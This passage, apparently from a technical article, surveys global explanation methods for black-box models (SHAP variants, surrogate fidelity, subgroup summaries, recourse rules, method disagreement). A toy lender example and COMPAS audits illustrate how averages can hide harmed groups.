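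Proxies for a protected trait are harder to assess. If a model leaves out race but uses inputs correlated with it, interventional SHAP gives race zero credit. This is correct in that the model doesn't use race as an input, but racial groups may still get different scores. Chen and colleagues suggest that conditional SHAP could reveal this indirect dependence. In one of their examples, it gave credit to body mass index in a model of death risk that used waist circumference but not body mass index.

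However, a supervisor with data on race could find a proxy more directly by comparing the model's average output across groups. Mohseni and colleagues derive a formula showing that if a model uses one input and ignores a second, the second input's conditional score is half the gap between the average output for people who share its value and the average for everyone. Comparing the averages directly gives the whole gap, and the result doesn't depend on how many other columns the dataset has. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler methods, such as checking correlations, can also find proxies.

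Conditional SHAP is also harder to compute. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) finds it highly sensitive to sparse data. For instance, if applicants' incomes were recorded to the cent, often nobody else would have the same income as a given applicant, so revealing the income alone would identify the applicant and account for the whole score.

Researchers still disagree about which version to prefer. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends the interventional version as the default for tabular data and discusses the conditional one for cases where inputs are structurally related. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, says the choice is "not a settled matter" and that the two versions estimate different quantities. He prefers the conditional version for studying which inputs carry information, and provides confidence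 intervals for dataset-level conditional scores. Mohseni and colleagues don't trust either version on its own.

The interventional version is the better starting point for holding a lender to account, because the lender is responsible for what its model uses. However, an outsider may not be able to compute it. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) estimates attribution scores from data and predictions alone, and acknowledges that only explanations true to the data are possible without access to the model. In the postcode example, a litigant with the lender's complete records could not tell whether the model used A or the flag, because the two always match. Running the model on one applicant with the flag changed would show which it used.

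Analysts can avoid part of the dispute by treating closely linked inputs as one. Sudjianto and Burakov group a borrower's credit limit, balance and utilisation. Utilisation is the balance divided by the limit, so changing one of the three alone would create an impossible record. If the toy lender grouped A with the matching flag, both versions of SHAP would give the pair 0.0196.

### What to report about the data

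*Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a ten-item checklist for studies that report attribution scores. Its sample entry for a credit model names the 14 inputs, the interventional method and a reference sample of 1,000 cases from the training data, and warns that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71. The checklist is mainly for individual explanations. To repeat a dataset-level one, another analyst would need to know:

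- who is in the average, over what dates, and whether it includes people the organisation refused
- whom they are compared with, if that is a different group
- which version of the model produced the outputs, and whether the summary explains the score, decision or error
- how the method fills in or shuffles inputs, and which inputs are strongly correlated or grouped
- how the analyst prepared the inputs
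- the sample size and random seed, if the method samples

*SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) finds that routine choices about how to encode an input during data preparation affect the results. Suppose the toy lender replaced its missed-payment input with separate inputs for missed rent, card, phone and car payments, each applying to a different 12.5% of applicants and each adding 0.20. The model would score everyone as before, but each new input would have a mean absolute SHAP score of only 0.044, and low income would rank first. The random seed also matters because, as *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) explains, the software fills in missing values by drawing cases from the reference data, so two runs can give the same person different SHAP scores.

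These details would let an expert reproduce the lender's ranking, but they wouldn't stop Dana from misreading it. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* that whoever provides an explanation should state in plain language which conclusions it supports and which it doesn't. Their examples are for individual explanations, but the idea also applies to dataset-level ones. The lender would have to write beside the figure of 0.0196 that it describes average effects on scores across all 1,000 applicants, that the ranking is different at the university branch, and that the figure does not show why anyone was refused.

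## Building a simpler model as the explanation and measuring its agreement

An importance ranking names the inputs that matter, but the reader still has to guess how they combine into a decision. A surrogate model answers that with a rule people can follow. It is a simple model, such as a small decision tree, that copies a black-box model's outputs. Building one takes four steps:

1. Collect cases, such as last year's applicants, and set some aside for testing.
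2. Run the black-box model on the rest and record its outputs.
3. Fit a small tree or a short set of rules to those outputs, ignoring what the borrowers later did.
4. Run both models on the cases set aside and count how often they agree.

A surrogate's fidelity is the share of cases on which its predictions match those of the model it explains. Fidelity differs from accuracy, which compares a model's predictions with real outcomes, so a surrogate can have perfect fidelity to an inaccurate model.

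### Small trees that copy neural networks

An influential early example is TREPAN, an algorithm Craven and Shavlik presented in the mid-1990s in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. Many earlier methods depended on how a neural network was built or trained, but TREPAN only has to run the network on cases, so it also works on other black-box models.

An ordinary decision tree runs short of data as it grows, because each question divides the remaining cases. TREPAN avoids this by generating more cases that fit the answers so far and running the network on them. It uses at least 1,000 cases to choose each question. It always extends the branch where agreement between the tree and the network could increase most. It estimates this potential increase by multiplying the share of cases that reach the branch by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree.

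Craven and Shavlik limited the trees to 15 questions and tested them on four tasks. For comparison, they trained ordinary trees on the real outcomes.

| Task | TREPAN's agreement with the network | Network's accuracy | TREPAN's accuracy | Ordinary tree's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% |
| DNA promoters | 85.7% | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 92.4% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% |
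| Congressional votes | 95.9% | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% |

The TREPAN trees averaged between 9 and 12 questions, while the ordinary tree for the protein task had 155. But a single TREPAN question can be complicated, such as whether at least two of three conditions hold, and Craven and Shavlik judged readability by size without testing any readers. TREPAN also draws each input of its invented cases separately, so those cases can describe impossible people, as shuffled data can. The agreement figures avoid this problem because they come from real test cases.

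### Trading agreement for brevity

A larger tree usually agrees with the black box more often, but people find it harder to use. *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) combines both goals in a single objective. Its method, MUSE, closely follows BETA, from *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Caruana and colleagues, 2017). Both methods produce rules on two levels. The outer level describes a group, such as patients who smoke and don't exercise, and the inner level gives the model's predictions within it. The rules are chosen to agree with the model and cover most people, with few conditions and little overlap between rules.

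On a neural network that diagnosed depression from 33,000 people's records, MUSE reached about 80% agreement with an average of 10 conditions per rule, while rival methods needed at least 20. The 2017 paper reports about 85% agreement for BETA. In a study with 33 participants, those who saw MUSE's rules answered 94.5% of questions about the model's behaviour correctly, compared with 89.2% and 83.7% for two rival methods. They also answered faster.

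However, the researchers marked the answers against the rules, not the neural network's output. A participant could get full marks and still be wrong about the network's output for a fifth of patients. The study is good evidence that people can read the rules, but it doesn't show that they understood the network. The 80% agreement also doesn't mean much unless we know how often the network gives its most common answer.

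### Ninety-eight per cent agreement and no refusals

The toy lender shows how misleading an average can be. The shortest possible surrogate for its decisions is "approve everyone".

| Applicants | Number | Agreement with the lender's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 98% |
| Approved | 980 | 100% |
| Refused | 20 | 0% |
| Missed a payment | 500 | 98% |
| Low income | 500 | 98% |
| Moved recently | 20 | 0% |

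A tree that asks only whether the applicant has moved in the past year would always agree with the model. But its average agreement is only two points higher than that of "approve everyone", so an algorithm that favors shorter explanations could reject it. Testing on new cases may not help. A random test set of 100 applicants has about a 12% chance of containing no refusals, in which case "approve everyone" would score 100%.

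Analysts should report fidelity separately for each decision, with the number of test cases behind each figure. For comparison, they should also report the fidelity of a rule that always predicts the most common decision. *NN2Rules* (2022) reports fidelity on the test cases that the neural network got wrong, which is useful to someone looking for errors in a model.

Fidelity can also vary between groups of people. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks and logistic regressions on four public datasets about income, bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. They copied each model with a small decision tree and with an additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input. The largest gap was in the bar-exam data, where the additive copy of the neural network agreed with the network 13.5 percentage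 points less often for one racial group than on average. In the other three datasets, no group was more than 1.5 points below average.

Comparing each group's fidelity with the average can understate the gap between groups, because the largest group dominates the average. One tree fitted to the income data had a fidelity gap of 4.5 points between men and women, though neither group was more than 1.5 points below average. The minority group did not always have the lowest fidelity. Balagopalan and colleagues tried training the surrogate on equal numbers from each group, but this didn't reliably reduce the gaps and made one much larger.

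They also prove how these errors distort a check for discrimination. Let B be the black-box model's decision and E the surrogate's, with 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval. Then for any two groups,

gap in refusal rates under E − gap under B = mean of (E − B) in group 1 − mean of (E − B) in group 2

Suppose all 20 of the toy lender's recent movers belong to an ethnic minority of 100 people. The lender refuses 20% of the minority and nobody else, but the simpler model, "approve everyone", has no gap in refusal rates between the minority and everyone else.

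This distortion can occur even when agreement rates are equal across groups. If a surrogate agrees with the model on 90% of cases in each group, but its errors are all wrongly predicted refusals in one group and wrongly predicted approvals in the other, it will misstate the gap in refusal rates by 20 percentage points. A fidelity report for a discrimination case therefore has to give both the number and direction of the errors in each group.

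Later work has found uneven fidelity in other settings. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a study of healthcare predictions in which SHAP and LIME explanations had lower fidelity for minority patients. In *Faithful to What?* (2025), a linear copy of a neural network trained on Californian housing data had a fidelity score of about 0.65 on ordinary test data, but only 0.289 in the lowest-income areas. A lender can't tell from either result how large its own gap would be, so it has to measure it.

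### Summaries assembled from individual explanations

An analyst can also compute many individual explanations and look for patterns, instead of copying the whole model. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) show in *EXSUM* that patterns found by eye can be badly wrong. They studied a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative. In one sentence, the word "memorable" had a SHAP score of 0.48, which suggests that words more positive than "memorable" would score at least as high. That rule applied to 1.6% of the words in the data but held for only 3.1% of those. To make it hold about 90% of the time, they had to lower the minimum score to −0.01, which makes the rule almost useless.

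ExSum attaches three numbers to each rule: coverage (how often it applies), validity (how often it then holds) and sharpness (how narrow its prediction is). Zhou and colleagues wrote their rules using 300 sentences and measured them on 1,910 others, so a reader gets a tested error rate for a stated pattern in the attribution scores. ExSum doesn't guarantee that those scores describe the model well, or that the exceptions are harmless. In the toy lender example, the rule "if an applicant has missed a payment, that input has their highest SHAP score" holds for 490 of the 500 people it covers. The ten exceptions are Dana and the nine others the lender refused.

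ExplainReduce (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) starts with many simple models, typically one fitted around each case, and keeps a handful. In the paper's experiments, as few as five could closely reproduce a black-box model's outputs on many problems. One version aims to maximise coverage, the share of cases for which at least one chosen model is accurate to within a set tolerance. The algorithm adds one model at a time and is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible coverage. If the best five models would cover 95% of cases, the algorithm's five are guaranteed to cover only about 60%, though results in the experiments were close to the best possible.

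This kind of coverage also requires only one model in the set to fit each case. For the toy lender, a model that always approves and a model that always refuses would together cover all 1,000 applicants without error, but nobody could use them to work out who gets a loan. A useful report must therefore also specify which model applies to each applicant.

Koriche and Bounia offer a more formal guarantee for their global probabilistic explanations, the small sets of inputs that they score by comparing matched pairs of people. Their algorithm finds, with a chosen probability, a set whose rate of mismatched decisions is within a margin ε of the lowest rate possible for a set of that size. For a neural network trained on a German credit dataset, the best three inputs were whether the applicant had a checking account, the length of the loan and the amount of savings. Pairs of people who matched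 on all three still got different decisions 24.7% of the time.

The guarantee depends heavily on ε. Koriche and Bounia generally set it to 0.35, which makes the guarantee very weak because the mismatch rate can never exceed 0.5. They also used only a hundredth of the samples the proof requires. The results were still much better than guaranteed, and on the real datasets the algorithm's rate was always within 0.004 of the best. For the toy lender, even an ε of 0.05 would be too loose, because payment history scores 96% and the address input scores 100%, a gap of only 0.04.

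The proof also assumes that inputs are independent. For a network trained on data about COMPAS defendants, the best three inputs included whether someone was over 31 and whether they were under 25. Because the proof treats these as independent, the result is partly based on invented people who are both over 31 and under 25.

### Auditing a score from records alone

Outsiders often can't run a model, but they may be able to get records of its scores. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, train two readable models on such records. The mimic model predicts the score, and the outcome model predicts what happened to each person. Both are sums of curves, so an auditor can compare them input by input. If the mimic model adds more risk for some group than the outcome model does, the score may be too harsh on that group, although the recorded outcomes may themselves reflect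 discrimination.

Tan and colleagues first tried this on two scores they already knew something about. One was a simple formula for predicting whether a person stopped by New York police had a weapon, with weights of 3, 1 and 1 on three facts. The mimic model recovered those weights and gave the other inputs zero weight. The other was a Chicago police score for the risk of involvement in a shooting. The police said it used eight of the 16 recorded inputs, and not race or sex. The mimic model gave weight only to those eight, even though the unused inputs would have helped to predict shootings. So a surrogate can sometimes identify the inputs a model uses, if the records contain them.

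COMPAS was much harder to copy. No mimic model, including a random forest, got its typical error below about 2 points on COMPAS's ten-point scale, and training on 3,000 more people barely reduced the error. Tan and colleagues suspected that the records lacked some of COMPAS's inputs. If a missing input also helps to predict reoffending, the mimic and outcome models should tend to be wrong about the same people. The two models' errors had a small positive correlation for COMPAS, between 0.10 and 0.13, and a correlation close to zero for the other three scores.

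### ProPublica's regression and Rudin's objections

The news organisation ProPublica had obtained those COMPAS records from Broward County through a public records request. It fitted a linear model to the scores, with race as an input, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history.

Rudin objects that ProPublica's model wasn't an explanation of COMPAS. A surrogate can predict a model's outputs from inputs the model never uses, as long as they are correlated with the ones it does use. COMPAS also appears to be nonlinear. If its scores fall with age along a curve, a linear model will miss part of the effect of age, and if it includes race, it may attribute some of the missed effect to race when racial groups differ in age.

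The toy lender's postcode flag is an extreme case because it matches a recent move for every applicant. The surrogate "refuse anyone with the flag" agrees with all 1,000 decisions, although the lender's model ignores the flag. *How do I fool you?* (2019) also shows that a surrogate with perfect fidelity can use different inputs from the model. It describes a way to build surrogates that leave out inputs users would find objectionable, which a lender could use to hide its model's reliance on them.

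Rudin is right that the regression didn't prove COMPAS uses race. Tan and colleagues' mimic model also gave Black defendants a higher risk than the outcomes seemed to justify, but some inputs were probably missing, so race may have been a proxy for something else. Rudin, however, says only that COMPAS may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. Running COMPAS twice on the same records, with only race changed, would show whether it uses race directly, but outsiders can't do that. Rudin's objection doesn't affect comparisons of error rates by race, which don't need a surrogate.

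Another of Rudin's objections applies even when a surrogate uses the right inputs. If an explanation is correct 90% of the time and a reader can't tell which cases are wrong, the reader can't trust it for any single case. This is one of her reasons for preferring interpretable models.

### Claims that survive a stated error

Rudin's 90% argument is convincing for someone in Dana's position, who couldn't tell whether a reason taken from a surrogate with 90% fidelity was true of her. It is less convincing for a supervisor, who may only want to know whether a short rule accounts for most of last year's decisions. A 10% error rate doesn't undermine that claim, because the claim is about most decisions, not every one. Rudin's term "summaries of predictions" suits this use.

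Rudin has developed such summaries herself. *Globally-Consistent Rule-Based Summary-Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Rudin and Shaposhnik, 2019) applies them to credit risk. As the title indicates, the rules must be consistent with the model's predictions across the data. For the toy lender, "All 20 applicants who had moved recently were refused" would qualify. It is exactly true whether the model uses the address or the flag.

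The evidence needed depends on the claim:

| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| A short rule matches most of last year's decisions | Agreement on test cases, by decision |
| The lender refused nearly everyone in a certain group | Agreement within that group, or simply a count of its decisions |
| The lender's stated policy doesn't match its decisions | Recorded decisions that contradict the policy |
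| The model uses a person's address | Running the model with only the address changed |
| Dana's recent move led to her refusal | Running the model on her record with a different moving date |
| The rule will hold for next year's applicants | A large enough sample, and evidence that the applicants and the model haven't changed |

A surrogate can directly support the first claim. For the second and third, it helps an investigator find the pattern, but the proof comes from the lender's records. That help is valuable because an investigator with 30 inputs and no suspicions wouldn't otherwise know which groups to count. For the claims about the model's use of an address and about Dana, the surrogate only suggests what to test.

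How confidently a rule can be applied to future applicants also depends on how many cases it covers. If a rule holds for all of 300 randomly chosen people, the 95% upper confidence limit on the exception rate among similar people is about 1%. For the 20 recent movers, the limit is 14%, even though the rule held for all of them.

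## Checking which groups the average hides

The toy lender's 20 recent movers are also easy to miss in an importance ranking. The address input ranks last, with a mean absolute SHAP score of 0.0196. If we average over those 20 alone, keeping all 1,000 as the baseline, the address input scores 0.49, payment history 0.10 and income 0.05.

The main objection to dataset-level explanations is that a summary can be true of the dataset but false of the people the model harms. A surrogate has a related problem when it matches its model less often for some groups, but a ranking can mislead even if every score in it is exact.

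The objection is a strong argument against relying on one average for everybody. It is a weaker argument against dataset-level explanations in general, because a summary of the 20 refused applicants is also a dataset-level explanation. The hard part is knowing which group to summarize.

### Three ways to lose people in an average

The toy lender's address rule has a large effect on a small number of people. A ranking by average score hides this kind of effect, but an effect curve shows it. Setting everyone to "recent mover" raises the refusal rate from 0% to 100%, however few recent movers there are.

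Effect curves have a different weakness because opposite effects can cancel, as they do in the flat curves for two multiplied inputs. Suppose the model added 0.20 for a recent move if the applicant had a low income and subtracted 0.20 otherwise. Half the applicants have low incomes, so the curve would be flat even though a move would change everyone's score. Gender could have had opposite effects like these in Rotterdam's welfare model.

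Other inputs matter only in combination. If the lender refused people at 0.40 instead of 0.50, a missed payment would change the decision only for applicants with low incomes who hadn't moved recently, since the lender refuses recent movers anyway. Giving everyone a missed payment would raise the refusal rate from 2% to 51%. This average increase of 49 points hides the difference between people with low incomes, whose refusal rate would rise by 98 points, and everyone else, whose rate would stay the same.

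### Other rankings of the same scores

Okeson and colleagues examined the step that turns individual SHAP scores into a ranking. They object that the usual mean absolute score discards most of the information about how the scores vary and can conceal how a model treats a particular group, such as older patients. They compared it with three other statistics:

- the range, which is an input's highest score minus its lowest
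- the typical range, which is the 95th percentile minus the 5th, so that a few extreme cases don't count
- the frequency in the top three, which is the share of people for whom the input has one of the three largest absolute scores

The toy lender has only three inputs, so the table uses the top one instead of the top three.

| Statistic | M | L | A | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute score | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.0196 | M |
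| Range | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 | A |
| Typical range | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | M |
| Share of people for whom it scores highest | 98% | 0% | 2% | M |
| Mean absolute score among the 20 refused | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.49 | A |

The address rule shows up in the range but not in the typical range, which is designed to ignore a few unusual cases. Here, those cases are the people the lender refused.

Okeson and colleagues calculated the four statistics for two real models. The first used 1994 US census data (the Adult dataset) to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. Capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute score but second by range, because a few people had unusually large losses. Capital gain ranked third by mean absolute score, at 0.73, but was among the top three inputs for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours had a lower mean absolute score, 0.43, but were among the top three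 for 34%.

The second model used NHANES, a long-term health study, to predict the risk of death. Red and white blood cell counts both had a large range, but only the white cell count also had a large typical range. The white cell count therefore mattered for a sizeable group of patients, while the red cell count may have mattered only for a few outliers.

All ten developers in the researchers' preliminary interviews used the standard ranking, partly to decide which inputs to study closely, so they might overlook an input near the bottom. Some knew of this risk and mentioned that the average undervalues inputs that are rarely present but have a large influence when they are. One called ranking by importance "somewhat arbitrary".

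Seven of the ten took part in the main study, three with the health model and four with the income model. Each participant first looked at a notebook with the standard ranking and plots of the individual scores, then at one that added the other three rankings. Both times, the interviewer asked them what the model had learned, how they would explain it to a non-developer, and what they would do next to look for bugs.

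With the standard ranking, participants mostly talked about three to five top inputs. The extra rankings made them less sure of their answers, and one said the rankings had "broadened my confidence intervals" on how much each input mattered. Five of the seven participants talked about investigating inputs whose position differed between rankings. One of them worked out that outliers had pushed capital gain up the standard ranking. Another used the top-three ranking to pick out diastolic blood pressure and found patients with readings below 20, which were probably missing values or typing errors.

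The participants became less certain, as the researchers had hoped, but the study didn't measure whether their answers became more accurate. Everyone also saw the notebooks in the same order, so some of the doubt may have come from answering the same questions twice. Participants had been overconfident with the first notebook, even though its plots already contained much of the extra information. Their main complaint was about time, and one said that in industry it would be easy to skip the extra rankings.

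### Grouping people by their explanations

A different approach is to look for groups of people whose explanations are alike and summarise each group separately. Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019), in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, do this with a method called GAM:

1. Compute attribution scores for each person, drop the signs, and scale them to add up to 1.
2. Measure how far apart two people are by how differently their scores rank the inputs, with more weight on the important inputs.
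3. Pick a few people at random as representatives and assign everyone else to the nearest one.
4. Within each group, choose the most central person as the new representative, and repeat until the groups settle.
5. Report each representative's scores and the size of the group.

One test of GAM used synthetic data in which one input predicted the outcome for half the cases and a second input predicted it for the other half. Among 2,000 test cases, GAM found groups of 953 and 1,047 and ranked the correct input highest in each. When the split was 75% and 25%, it found groups of 72% and 28%. These results used LIME to score the inputs for each case. With another attribution method, GAM divided the evenly split data into groups of 610 and 1,390, and the group sizes varied greatly with the reference case chosen for comparison.

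For the toy lender, the best division into two groups would separate the 20 refused applicants from the other 980. But the algorithm starts with two applicants chosen at random, and there is a 96% chance that neither is a recent mover. A single run could easily miss the group, so an analyst would have to restart the algorithm many times.

GAM can also group people who have little in common except their scores, which makes the group hard to describe. *CohEx* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) requires each group's members to have similar inputs as well as similar scores. Its algorithm forms groups, recomputes each person's attribution scores using only the members of their own group, then regroups people and repeats. On a model of hourly bicycle rentals, individual scores differed less from their group's average than with any rival method. Some of that gain is automatic, because scores computed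 among similar people tend to be smaller.

Recomputing scores within each group could also hide the toy lender's address rule. If CohEx put the 20 recent movers in their own group, the address input would score zero, as it does whenever an analyst compares these movers only with each other.

CohEx's groups also change between runs. On a scale where 0% means chance agreement and 100% means identical groups, CohEx scored 44% on the bicycle data, while a method that forms groups with a decision tree scored 100%. An agency would struggle to defend a finding about a group that disappears when someone reruns the software.

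*Equi-explanation Maps* (Chowdhury, Rahimi and Allan, 2022) divides the range of possible inputs instead of the people. The method starts with a box that covers every input from its lowest to its highest value, and computes an explanation at each corner. If the explanations differ too much, it cuts the box in two along the input that makes the most difference, and repeats the process on each half. Finally, it merges neighbouring boxes with similar explanations and gives each resulting region one set of weights.

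On heart-disease and diabetes data, the maps agreed with the models on 86% and 88% of test points, compared with 49% to 62% for three rival methods. However, the researchers drew those points evenly from the whole range of inputs, including combinations that few or no patients have, so the figures could differ for real patients. The corners are artificial too, and their number doubles with each added input, reaching 16,384 for 14 inputs.

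The maps were also about five times as long as the rival explanations. In a study, ten students did 46% better with the maps than with MUSE's rules at identifying which inputs mattered in a given region, but slightly worse at predicting the model's output. Seven of the ten found the maps more informative, but only three found them easier to understand.

### Splitting an effect curve

When opposite effects cancel in a curve, the remedy is to draw separate curves for the people who differ. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, present a method called GADGET that looks for the best places to split:

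1. Draw a curve for each person, showing how the model's output for them changes as one input changes. The average of these curves is the partial dependence curve.
2. Measure how much the shapes of the individual curves differ.
3. Try dividing people by each of the other inputs, and keep the division that reduces the differences most.
4. Repeat within each part until further divisions gain little.
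5. Draw an average curve for each final group.

The method can do this for several inputs at once, and it also works with accumulated local effects and SHAP. In a model of bicycle rentals, demand on working days peaks at rush hour and falls in the middle of the day, while on other days the pattern is roughly reversed. The overall curve averages the two patterns together. Splitting the data once, into working and non-working days, removed 88% of the differences between individual curves.

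Herbinger and colleagues also trained a model on COMPAS risk scores for 3,373 Black and white defendants. On average, changing only a person's ethnicity or gender made a slight difference to the predicted risk. GADGET split people by age, at about 32, and then by number of earlier crimes. These differences were noticeably larger for older people with many earlier crimes and for younger people with few. Someone checking only the average could have dismissed the effect of ethnicity as negligible. The researchers note that this result describes their own model, not COMPAS itself.

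GADGET doesn't find every hidden group. The toy lender's address rule has the same effect on everyone, so the individual curves all have the same shape and GADGET doesn't split them. Even if some other input affected recent movers differently, there might be too few of them to form a group. Herbinger and colleagues required at least 40 cases per group in their simulations and at least 100 in a later example.

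The method can also find differences that aren't there. When two inputs had a correlation of 0.9, the version based on partial dependence chose the wrong input for its first split in 30% of runs on a neural network, while the version based on accumulated local effects always chose the right one. To filter out false differences, the researchers shuffle the outcomes, retrain the model many times, and keep only inputs whose curves differ more in the original model than in nearly all of the retrained ones. On a spam filter with 57 inputs, this test and a simpler one cut the number of inputs to examine to 12. GADGET then found five groups, so a reader would still have up to 60 curves to compare.

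### What would reverse a refusal, group by group

Summaries can also start from the people who received an unfavorable decision and describe what would have changed it. *Beyond Individualized Recourse* (Rawal and Lakkaraju, 2020) introduced AReS, which produces two-level rules like MUSE's, but its inner level gives changes that would reverse refusals within a group, such as foreign workers. AReS collects common combinations of facts as candidate changes, tests them by running the model on the changed records, and chooses a short list that works for many people and is easy to act on. Users can specify the groups they want to compare.

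The suggested changes often fail. On a German credit dataset, they reversed 78% of a neural network's refusals but only 40% of a random forest's. Rawal and Lakkaraju warn that such failures can mask a bias, especially against groups with few members in the data, and recommend printing each rule's success rate beside it.

A user study also tested whether people could spot discrimination with these summaries. It used a model that required people of one race to change twice as many facts as others, and showed 21 participants either AReS rules or averages of individual suggestions. Of those who saw the rules, 90% detected the bias, compared with 20% of those who saw the averages. The test favoured AReS because the biased model was itself a set of two-level rules. When the model was a neural network, 89% detected the bias with the rules and 44% with the averages. With logistic regression, 89%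 of each group detected it.

Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni (2023) argue in *GLOBE-CE* that one fixed change suits a group badly because some members are much closer to approval than others. Their method gives each group a single direction of change but lets the amount vary by person. It tries many random directions, keeps the one that reverses the most refusals, and finds the smallest change in that direction that would get each person approved. For example, the toy lender's refused applicants all need more time at their present address, but Dana needs another four months and someone who moved last week needs almost a year.

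On a dataset of home-equity credit lines, GLOBE-CE took about five seconds to find changes that would reverse the decision for 93% of the people a neural network had refused. AReS took nearly three hours and found them for only 5.4%. Yet AReS had the lower average cost (a measure of how much a person must change), at 1.0 against 4.3, because its average covered only the few people it had helped. A lender that reported only the average cost could likewise make refusals look easy to reverse by leaving out the people for whom no successful change was found.

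Ley and colleagues also ran a user study, with 16 participants left after exclusions. In one model, a rule was stricter for women than for men, but 90% of the refused women already met it and needed just one change to be approved. Most refused men needed two changes, so reversing a refusal was harder for men. Seven of the eight people who saw AReS rules thought the changes were biased, but none described the bias correctly. AReS had listed the rules without showing how many people each one applied to. Seven of the eight people who saw GLOBE-CE's output described the bias correctly.

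The groups were small, but any summary by group needs a count beside every rule. It also needs a defensible measure of how difficult each change is. Ley and colleagues count a switch from one category to another as one unit of difficulty, the same as a move of one tenth of the range of a numerical input. Finding a job and getting a telephone would therefore count as equally difficult. *GLANCE* (2024), a later method, also tries to help many people through changes that are easy to make, and lets the user limit the number of suggested changes, which it calls "actions".

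### Which groups to check first

Dividing people into more groups soon leaves too few in each. The toy lender's three yes/no facts divide its applicants into eight groups, four of which have only five people each. Ten such facts would give 1,024 possible groups, more than there are applicants. A summary can still describe exactly what the model did to five people, but it is weak evidence about the next person like them.

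Checking many groups also produces chance findings. If an analyst tests 100 groups for a difference at the usual 5% threshold, about five will appear to differ even if none does. A critic could publish those five. A lender could also search for a grouping that hides a real problem. For example, the toy lender could publish separate rankings for people with low and higher incomes, and for people with and without missed payments. This would look thorough, but the address input would not rank first in any of them.

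The data doesn't record some groups. Amsterdam's Smart Check model left out nationality, so a method that splits people only by the model's inputs could at best have found a group that happened to contain many non-Dutch applicants.

The best group to check first is the people who received the harmful decision, because the organisation's records already identify them. Comparing the toy lender's refused and accepted applicants would expose the address rule immediately. The next groups to check are those that the law protects or that complainants have named, chosen before anyone sees the results. Clustering and automatic splitting can then help find groups nobody had thought of. An analyst can search for these groups in one half of the data and check them in the other, although the toy lender would then have only about ten recent movers in each half.

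### Querying a summary instead of reading it

A summary that covers every group may be too long for anyone to read. *GLARE* (Vasu and Mangannavar, 2026) notes that an accurate global explanation of an image classifier can contain thousands of rules, and proposes letting people ask questions about it. The system stores individual explanations in a database. A language model translates a question such as "What percentage of bedroom images contain both bed and wall?" into a database query, and the system returns a short answer with statistics and example images.

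The language model was trained on 50,000 invented questions based on 24 templates. On 500 new questions of the same types, it retrieved the correct result 95.2% of the time. On 300 questions with unfamiliar wording or structure, it was right only 35% of the time. It got 12% of informally worded questions right, and none of the ten that asked for a comparison in an unfamiliar way.

Nearly all the queries for those 300 questions, including the wrong ones, ran without an error. For unfamiliar kinds of questions, the model tended to use the closest template it had learned. Vasu and Mangannavar regard this as graceful degradation, but a user could receive a fluent, accurate answer to a different question and have no reason to doubt it. A supervisor would need to see the query or a plain description of what the system had counted.

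Tests of GLARE have covered only image classifiers, and they measured the accuracy of its queries, not whether people understood the classifiers better. A similar system for loans would make it easy to check a suspicion about recent movers, but someone with no suspicions would have to start with a broader question, such as which inputs scored highest among the applicants the lender refused.

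## Checking whether another analyst would reach a different explanation

Suppose a supervisor asks two analysts which inputs matter most to the lender's model. The choice of reference data alone can change the ranking, but even if the analysts use the same data, they may give different answers because they used different methods or because one of them retrained the model and explained the new version. The supervisor then has to work out whether either analyst made a mistake, which is harder if one of them works for the lender.

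### When methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always explained a prediction with more than one method, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all ignored differences in the raw numbers, since each method has its own scale. They cared whether the methods ranked the same inputs highest, in the same order and with the same signs.

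Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The table below applies them to the toy lender, counting all three inputs as top inputs. The column for Dana compares two explanations of her score. The first is the formula's weights, which are 0.50 for the recent move, 0.20 for the missed payment and 0.10 for low income. A gradient method would give these weights because a gradient is the rate at which the output changes with each input. The second is her SHAP scores, which are +0.49, +0.10 and −0.05. The last column compares two rankings of the inputs across all 1,000 applicants, by mean absolute SHAP score (M, L, A) and by squared change after shuffling (M, A, L).

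| Measure | What it counts | Dana | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Top inputs that appear on both lists | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Rank agreement | Top inputs in the same place on both | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Sign agreement | Top inputs with the same sign on both | 2 of 3 | No signs |
| Signed rank agreement | Top inputs with the same place and sign | 2 of 3 | No signs |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of order, from −1 to 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
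| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of inputs in the same order | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

Dana's two explanations give income opposite signs, but both are correct. Low income has a positive weight because it raises anyone's score. Dana's SHAP score for it is negative because her income isn't low. One data scientist in the interviews described a similar conflict over whether a bankruptcy had counted for or against a loan denial. They would have trusted the prediction under one explanation but not the other. It would have helped to check first whether the two methods were measuring the same thing.

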